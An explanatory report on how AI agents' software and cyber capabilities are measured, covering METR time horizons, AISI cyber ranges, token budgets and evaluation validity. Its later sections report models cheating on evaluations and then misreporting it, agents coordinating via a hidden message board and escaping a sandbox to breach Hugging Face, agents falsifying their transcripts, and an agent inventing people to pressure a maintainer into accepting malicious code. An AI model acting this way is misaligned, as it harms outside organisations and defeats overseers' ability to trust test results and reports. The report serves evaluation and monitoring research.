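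METR also defines long tasks strictly. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. Network intrusions are also long in this sense.

### Fitting the curve

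The calculation starts with how long each task takes a human. METR then chooses a scaffold using a small set of practice tasks and runs the agent on a separate, larger set, currently six times per task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and rescore them where necessary. METR then has a human time and several successes and failures for every task.

Models generally succeed less often as tasks get longer, but the results are scattered, so METR fits a smooth logistic curve through them:

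$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\right)}$$

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. METR chooses the values of h and β that best match the observed successes and failures. It gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble many others in the suite, so that ten versions of one puzzle don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

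Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 10 to 20 minutes is as big a step as going from 10 to 20 hours. Each doubling multiplies the odds of success by $e^{-\beta}$. Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which the model succeeds with any other probability q:

$$t_q = h \times 2^{-\ln\left(q/(1-q)\right)/\beta}$$

In January 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Suppose β is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration. For an 80% success rate, q/(1 − q) is 4, whose natural logarithm is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and halving 320 minutes 2.31 times gives an 80% horizon of about 65 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. On the same curve, the model would succeed 28% of the time at 16-hour tasks, which are three times as long as its 50% horizon.

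The illustrative β of 0.6 is realistic. It makes the 80% horizon roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizon, which matches what Kwa and colleagues found. METR's first figures for GPT-5, relayed on the forum LessWrong by tdko (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. That ratio of 5.5 implies a β of about 0.56.

Kwa and colleagues adapted this method from item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams. Exam analysts usually work out how hard each question is from who gets it right. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. This gives the result a unit that anyone can understand, but the method works only to the extent that human time predicts how hard tasks are for models.

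To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, and fits a new curve to each sample. For Opus 4.5, 95% of the resulting horizons fell between 170 and 729 minutes.

### METR's results

The first five rows below come from Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026. The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

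| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

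On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, from the same month, puts the effect on recent models at up to 20%. The January values for recent models are therefore a little high, but the Opus 4.6 value dates from after the correction. A 20% reduction would take Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256, which is still well inside its interval.

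METR measures the pace of progress by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. The slope gives a doubling time, D, and the horizon grows by a factor of $2^{365/D}$ in a year. The answer depends a lot on where the line starts:

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks | Growth per year at the newer figure |
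|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

For the trend line starting in 2019, METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. People who quote a doubling time of seven months or three months can both be citing METR correctly, but the two figures give vastly different projections a few years ahead.

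METR published a larger update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the evidence on the abilities that matter for AI research and describes them as getting harder to measure. The new suite includes tasks that METR thinks would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that time horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, they grow about tenfold in a year.

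These two figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier results. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon rose from 12 hours to 40 in the seven months between Opus 4.6 and Astra, doubling about every four months. Forecasts had mostly been lower. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated their original trend to a working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September 2026, it would reach 167 hours in spring 2027. That is also only an extrapolation, and the date could be too early or too late.

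### AISI's cyber horizons

AISI applies the same idea to its suite of single-skill cyber tasks and reports the horizon at 80% success. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which lowers the scores but keeps models from different years comparable. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

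In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year. The revised estimate counts from late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. AISI describes the change as an acceleration, but part of it could come from the starting date, since AISI's December 2025 trends report covered cyber tasks from early 2023.

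The trend is based on so few leading models that one unusual result might have produced it. AISI checked this by leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It also calculated METR's doubling time at 80% success over a similar period and got 4.2 months. The agreement is encouraging, but the two organisations tested many of the same models on the same general kind of task, so their results are not fully independent.

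Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than the trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell how much better, because they passed nearly all of its longest tasks. AISI can only fit the curve well if a model starts failing as the tasks get longer. If a model passed everything, a longer horizon would always match the results at least as well as a shorter one, and the best estimate would be infinite. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 failed other tasks in the suite, so AISI could still draw curves for them, but with very high upper limits. AISI left open whether the two results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

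AISI didn't use its cyber ranges for this calculation because it had only two at the time. An 80% horizon of an hour therefore doesn't mean that a model could carry out an hour of a real intrusion with 80% reliability.

### Few long tasks, uncertain human times

METR ran into the same ceiling. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which is why its interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might therefore have been a statistical artefact. METR's staff made a similar point, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on the January suite are unreliable.

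Adding longer tasks helps with this, but it makes it harder to measure how long people take. Kwa and colleagues collected 2,529 hours of human attempts for the whole original study. Having three people try each of thirty 40-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours, and some people would give up. METR will probably have to keep relying on estimates for most tasks of that length.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the human data more generally, arguing that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR says that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They may well be faster than ordinary professionals, which would make tasks look shorter than they are.

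If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, but the doubling time doesn't change. If that factor grows with the length of the task, the true doubling time is shorter than the measured one. Suppose the true time is proportional to $t^a$, where $t$ is the recorded time. If the measured doubling time is $D$, the true one is $D/a$. For example, if METR's one-hour tasks really take an hour but its eight-hour tasks really take sixteen, three doublings in recorded time are four in true time. So $a$ is 4/3, and a measured doubling time of 131 days becomes 98.

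ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested several such errors on METR's data. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Taking account of failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These results deserve some caution because they come from a pseudonymous forum post with code written almost entirely by AI, though the code is public. The analysis also couldn't test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which might affect the doubling time. If it did, the long tasks look too short and the true growth is faster than METR reports.

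### Is human time the right scale?

Even perfect human times might be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for a model. *The latest AI scaling graph* calls the premise flawed, though it praises the care that went into the tasks. One of METR's tasks is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies, which takes people almost 24 hours. A model might fail because of the number of rules or because of one subtle trap that takes a person ten minutes, and the human time is the same in both cases.

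Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked how well human time predicts difficulty for AI across METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He replaced the assumed straight line between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly any harder for models than two-minute ones. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

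This probably accounts for some of the fast growth since 2024. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, so its successors had to cross most of the flat stretch. But it can't account for the later growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, which was all above the flat stretch. Over that year the horizon went from 1 hour to 12, doubling about every 100 days.

### Which tasks are in the suite?

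The mix of tasks can change METR's estimates a lot. When METR moved from its original suite to the January 2026 one, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR changed its testing software at the same time, but the old and new software gave fairly similar results when METR compared them directly. Most of the shift came from the tasks, along with some random variation. Neither suite is a random sample of software work, so neither set of estimates can be treated as correct for software work in general.

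METR replies that the growth trend is more consistent than the horizon values, because it found similar exponential trends in other fields where the horizons were very different. But all the tasks need an automatic grader or something close to it, and developers train models most heavily on problems that a computer can check, which weakens this reply. METR began to address this in its November update. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

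Developers' records of their own work offer another check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what models can do on real research, and that the gap is growing. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company estimates how often its agents complete real research tasks without help:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
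|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Putting the middle of each range into the logistic formula gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The March figure is less certain because it lies outside the range of the data. On these figures, the horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months, so the claim of a growing gap looks plausible. METR's figure for Astra, a work week, is about 18 times longer than the October figure.

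Much of the 18-fold gap may arise because METR's own staff work 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors, so the gap doesn't necessarily refute METR's number. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the project, work that takes them two hours could take one of METR's contractors a day or more. The messiness of real research presumably explains some of the rest. For cyber attacks, the contractor is probably the better comparison, since an intruder doesn't know the victim's network either. But real networks are messy too, and mistakes rarely have consequences in METR's tasks.

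### What a 50% success rate leaves out

Critics have objected to the 50% bar since METR first published the graph, because a tool that fails half the time is useless for many purposes. METR also reports 80% horizons, which have grown at a similar rate. It doesn't report higher ones because the measurement becomes unreliable. With β at 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 320 minutes would have a 99% horizon of about 1.6 minutes, so METR would need a very large number of very short tasks, with almost no errors in them. If one task in fifty were impossible because of a fault, a perfect model would score 98% and have no 99% horizon.

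The 50% figure also doesn't measure how much retries would help an attacker. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So with enough attempts, an attacker using GPT-5 could expect to complete about two-thirds of such tasks.

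## What makes a score too low or too high?

A success rate or time horizon is accurate only if the passes and failures behind it are genuine. A model can fail a task within its abilities because it ran out of tokens, had poor tools, refused to continue or held back on purpose. It can also pass a task it couldn't have solved without cheating, and in 2026 this happened often enough to make one of METR's results unreliable.

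### Token budgets

Until late 2025, a small token budget did little to lower scores, because models tended to get stuck early or lose track of what they had done. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, suggests that this has changed. AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as unsolved.

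AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points for each of 4.6 doublings, so the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but the total grows with many tasks and repeats.

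Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose 5% of $2 attempts succeed, 30% of $10 attempts and 35% of $40 attempts. The cost per success is then $40, $33 and $114, so the middle budget is the most economical. But an attacker who badly wants to get into one system may be willing to pay $114, so a tester looking for the limit of a model's ability should sometimes use a larger budget than the most economical one.

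In AISI's larger study, which came out in July, McFadyen and colleagues compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five attempts per task in each condition. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models they examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. The bar for improvement was fairly low, since a model counts as improving if ten times more tokens would add just one percentage point at the current rate. The cyber results reuse data that AISI had already collected, so they don't independently confirm the March study.

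Extra tokens helped more on some benchmarks than others. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On a benchmark of medical conversations, a much larger budget added almost nothing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. Hacking gives that kind of feedback constantly, so a low token cap is especially likely to make cyber scores too low.

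A token cap also affects long tasks more than short ones. AISI looked at the fewest tokens any agent needed for each of 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. That minimum is roughly 1.6 to 2 times as high when a task takes a person twice as long. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated attack on a company, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Time horizons are very sensitive to the token budget. For the best models, AISI estimates an 80% cyber horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. If the doubling time at the smaller budget was still the 4.7 months AISI reported earlier, it would be about 2.9 months at the larger one. AISI now tests models at several budgets and recommends publishing the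 whole curve of performance against budget.

### Scaffolds, refusals and holding back

A model can use a budget of 50 million tokens only if its scaffold keeps shortening the transcript. AISI's scaffold did this in the March study, and AISI says it can't tell how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the models. Comparing models on the same type of scaffold makes the ranking fairer, but that scaffold may still suit one company's models better than another's. After a joint exercise with other countries' institutes, AISI repeated a warning that small changes in method can greatly affect the results.

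Some failures are easy to spot by reading a transcript of what the model did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faults in how agents used their tools. A simple pass rate counts both as failures, though neither is much evidence of the model's skill at the task.

To avoid refusals, evaluators test versions of models that refuse less, and they turn off classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI (2026) does this in its own cyber tests to estimate a model's maximum capability, and developers give AISI similar access. The score then estimates what someone could do if the safeguards failed, as they sometimes do. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for getting past the defences of even the best-protected systems.

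For the released product, such a score is closer to an upper limit than to a prediction. When ordinary customers ask for help with an attack, the model will often refuse or the product will block the request. The product's normal instructions and software also affect what a model does without being asked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models' propensity to compromise infrastructure during one cyber test can fall more than 100-fold with the set-up that ChatGPT uses. But a developer's own staff may work with the less restricted version, so the upper limit still matters inside the company.

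A model could also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. This is hard to detect because a deliberate failure can look like a genuine one. In December 2025, AISI published a comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging, based on an auditing game in which investigators try to uncover a model's hidden behaviour. Sandbagging is more plausible if a model can tell it is being tested. AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it, despite countermeasures. This doesn't show that any model has sandbagged. Evaluators have much better evidence of models doing the opposite and breaking the rules to get a higher score.

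### Cheating

Contamination, a faulty grader or cheating can make a score too high. Cheating is the hardest of the three to fix because the model keeps trying new ways to do it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. Cheating is hard to identify in a hacking test because the task itself is to break into a system, so it depends on whether the model attacks the intended target. AISI doesn't assume that a model that cheats intends to deceive.

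AISI put five models through 475 runs each, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. It didn't prompt any of them to cheat. A separate language model read the transcripts and flagged attempts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, from which the approximate number of runs follows:

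| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Number out of 475 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | about 60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | about 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | about 43 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | about 37 |

The margin of error on each rate is about 2 to 3 points, or somewhat more if cheating clusters on particular tasks. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating, though a modest link would be hard to detect with only five models. AISI thinks a model's training matters more. The rates are minimums, because the monitor misses some cases.

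Common shortcuts included searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that weren't the target and probing the test software for the answer. In one test, AISI had mistakenly made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt failed only because it had built those systems securely.

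The models didn't reliably acknowledge the cheating when AISI asked about their behaviour afterwards, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they mentioned the action but said the rules allowed it, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. They often didn't mention the shortcut in their written reasoning either, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

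These figures count attempts to cheat, but most of the harm to a score comes from attempts that succeed unnoticed. If a model cheats in 14% of its runs, undetected cheating can add at most 14 percentage points to its success rate. A time horizon can change far more than a success rate, because it may depend on a few long tasks. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated its published results.

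### Three time horizons for one model

METR found this out when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) reports that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. On some tasks it obtained information about the hidden tests that would grade its work, and on another it got hold of code containing the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended on what it did with these runs:

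| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each of these treatments has a flaw. Counting a cheating run as a failure is fair if the model cheated because it was stuck, but too harsh if it could have solved the task honestly and took a quicker route. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for a skill the task wasn't meant to test. Excluding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that best measure a strong model's ability, which is why the upper limit on the middle estimate is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

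Even the lowest figure, 11.3 hours, may be too high, because METR would have counted any cheating it missed as success. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours, taken at face value, would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, and that it did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. This judgement is reasonable but much weaker than a direct measurement, because a model can depart from the trend, and METR would normally use its own test to check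 for that.

OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to hide its misbehavior, so a lower cheating rate in future won't necessarily mean that a model behaves better.

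### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that require an agent to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it never meant to release, with some involvement from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be exploited. ExploitGym's developers hadn't intended this, but it isn't always easy to tell in advance whether a flaw can be exploited.

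The agents found a way to leave each other messages in an internal service that supplied them with software, and they used previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, counts about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, while a few that found the board declined to help. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part.

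The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and login details. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

OpenAI first said, on 21 July, that the models had been trying to get the test solutions. METR found that their main motive was probably to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed the scorer would also check whether they had found them in the intended way. OpenAI's version didn't include that check, so breaking into another company didn't improve their score. A final score on ExploitGym would have shown very little of this. The agents made no progress on many of their assigned tasks, yet carried out an intrusion that was harder than most tests.

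Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several earlier signs of models leaving their test environments. One team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI has since built more isolated sandboxes and tightened internet restrictions. It also requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

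### AISI's incident

AISI had its own incident less than two weeks later, for a different reason. It was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so the agents didn't have to escape from anything.

AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because the runs weren't independent. Some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

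In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

In some runs, a faulty instruction had led the agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its limits. Agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed, so the instruction doesn't fully explain the behaviour. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it didn't think it needed to. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the runs within an hour. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test.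 It is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task is solvable.

### Realism and containment

Testing a model without internet access is safer but less realistic, since real attackers can read documentation and download tools. A model that fails offline might have succeeded with one more tool. The two Astra models still had perfect scores on Zero Energy without internet access, so isolation wasn't much of a handicap, at least for them on that network.

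OpenAI compromised with a partial connection that only let its agents install software packages through an internal service, and the agents got out through that service. The better a model is at finding unknown flaws, the less its testers can rely on any single barrier, so containment is most likely to fail in the tests of hacking ability whose results would be most useful.

Some safeguards involve a similar choice. A classifier that blocks hacking requests would ruin a hacking test, but a monitor that alerts a person doesn't limit the model until someone stops the run. OpenAI already used such monitors for many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not for the evaluations in the Hugging Face incident. It could have added them there without lowering any scores. Stronger isolation has larger drawbacks, and OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter controls slow down research.

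### How good are the checks?

The most direct check is to read the transcripts, as AISI does for all its published capability results. This works well for a few hundred short runs, but whole cyber attacks produce far too much text to read this way. The investigators from METR and Redwood had about 1,300 very long transcripts from the Hugging Face incident. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable", and used around $400,000 worth of free model access from OpenAI.

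Agents can also falsify their transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agent had successfully changed parts to make it look as if it had run a different command. All the cases METR saw were small. The agents did this because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping a separate record that the agent can't access.

Automated monitors can read far more than people can, but they are best at catching behaviour that someone has already seen. AISI tested its monitor on cheating that people had found by hand, so the results are weak evidence of how well it catches forms that people overlooked. OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring methods, so this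 isn't a fair test of how well they would catch the next one.

OpenAI is confident in monitoring a model's reasoning, while AISI found that this reasoning often leaves cheating out. The length of the misbehaviour probably explains some of the difference. A monitor with a 20% chance of catching any one forbidden action will usually miss a single shortcut, but it has a 99% chance of catching at least one of 20 such actions if the chances are independent. A monitor can therefore be good at stopping a break-in that lasts for days and still miss a quick shortcut that inflates a score.

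Repairing broken tasks removes one of the main pressures to cheat, but it requires knowing which tasks are broken. If OpenAI dropped all 198 tasks that its models had never solved, it would remove the impossible ones, but also any very hard ones that a stronger model might solve. OpenAI is instead training models to say when a task seems broken, ask for clarification or stop. This should make tests safer, but it could also make scores too low, because a model trained to stop when a task looks impossible may give up on one it could have solved with more effort.

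## What do the scores say about attacks on real organisations?

Even an accurate score on a test network can be a poor guide to what would happen at a bank or a hospital, because the test networks are easier to attack than real ones in some ways and harder in others.

### What the ranges leave out

AISI's early ranges had no active defenders, defensive tools or penalties for setting off alerts, and all of these omissions help the attacker. On The Last Ones, a model could act in easily detectable ways without any defender responding.

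Zero Energy added software that looks for attacks on each machine, but Help Net Security lists many remaining gaps. The right-hand column below gives a judgement about each gap, since nobody has measured how much they matter.

| How Zero Energy differed from a real attack | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|
| No people or AI systems responded to alerts | Too high |
| A Windows protection was off, and recent updates were missing | Too high |
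| A mistake gave the models direct access to internal servers | Too high |
| The models only had to recover one administrator's secret | Too high, because a real attacker has more left to do |
| The models' cyber safeguards were off | Too high for people using the public products |
| The company had no real employees to deceive | Probably too low |
| The network had no old, neglected systems | Probably too low |
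| The models had no internet access and no human help | Too low |
| The company didn't use a cloud service to manage logins | Unclear |
| The network was small | Unclear, because there was less to search but also less to exploit |

The cloud gap affects most organisations, since AISI notes that a network kept entirely on a company's own premises is unusual today. A big cloud provider's login system may be harder to break into than a company's own, but one stolen account may give an attacker access to more systems.

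The missing response team is probably the most important gap, and it matters more the longer an attack takes. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance each hour of noticing and removing an intruder. The intruder would then have an 11% chance of lasting 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median run, and a 45% chance of lasting 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra would therefore be about four times as likely to finish. A real attacker might also slow down to avoid attention. GPT-6 Astra may not be very good at avoiding attention, since it did barely better than its predecessor on Irregular's evasion tasks.

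### The NCSC's reading

Alongside AISI's results, Britain's cyber-defence agency, the NCSC, published its own assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The agency's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the results a significant step up. Help Net Security reports that he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

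According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

These statements are consistent. A model that can break into a fairly well-kept network can probably break into a badly kept one that nobody is watching. That argument doesn't apply to a company with a good response team, because Zero Energy had none. "Some share" is a very cautious claim, since it would be true whether the share was 1% or 40%. AISI's results can't narrow it down unless we know how typical companies compare with the range.

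Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber abilities like GPT-6 Astra's to appear during 2027. AISI had estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones. If that lag is counted from Astra's release, such models would appear between January and April 2027. But AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will match the larger jumps in ability since April 2026. If they do, the safeguards will offer much less protection, because users can remove them from an open-weight model and run it where no developer can monitor its use.

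The NCSC advises organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also wants them to fix vulnerabilities within hours.

### Novices with chatbots, then agents without novices

AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to find out whether AI helps less skilled people carry out attacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run from September 2025 to January 2026. It had 157 participants, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half could not. They attempted three attack chains that covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

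Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. The uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a large effect. If half the participants were novices, each arm had about 39 novices and the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 20 points, so an 18-point gain would be compatible with anything from no uplift to nearly 40 points.

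The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, more than it helped with every step. Safeguards were also an obstacle, as half of the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups.

The models in the trial were soon out of date. RAND later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, with instructions that required no real knowledge of hacking. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, while the human participants had been given eight hours. Running the agents cost less than $20 in total.

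RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out these attacks. That's plausible, but no novices took part in the second study. RAND's researchers ran the agents themselves and stepped in when a process hung, which a beginner might not know how to do. One model also benefited from progress that a different model had left on a target, so at least one result wasn't independent. Nobody defended the targets, and RAND argues that future tests need defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

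### AISI attacks its own platform

Testers can avoid some of the problems with artificial networks by attacking a real system with its owner's permission. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a separate copy of the institute's research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The copy had the same defences as the live platform but no real data. AISI assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data.

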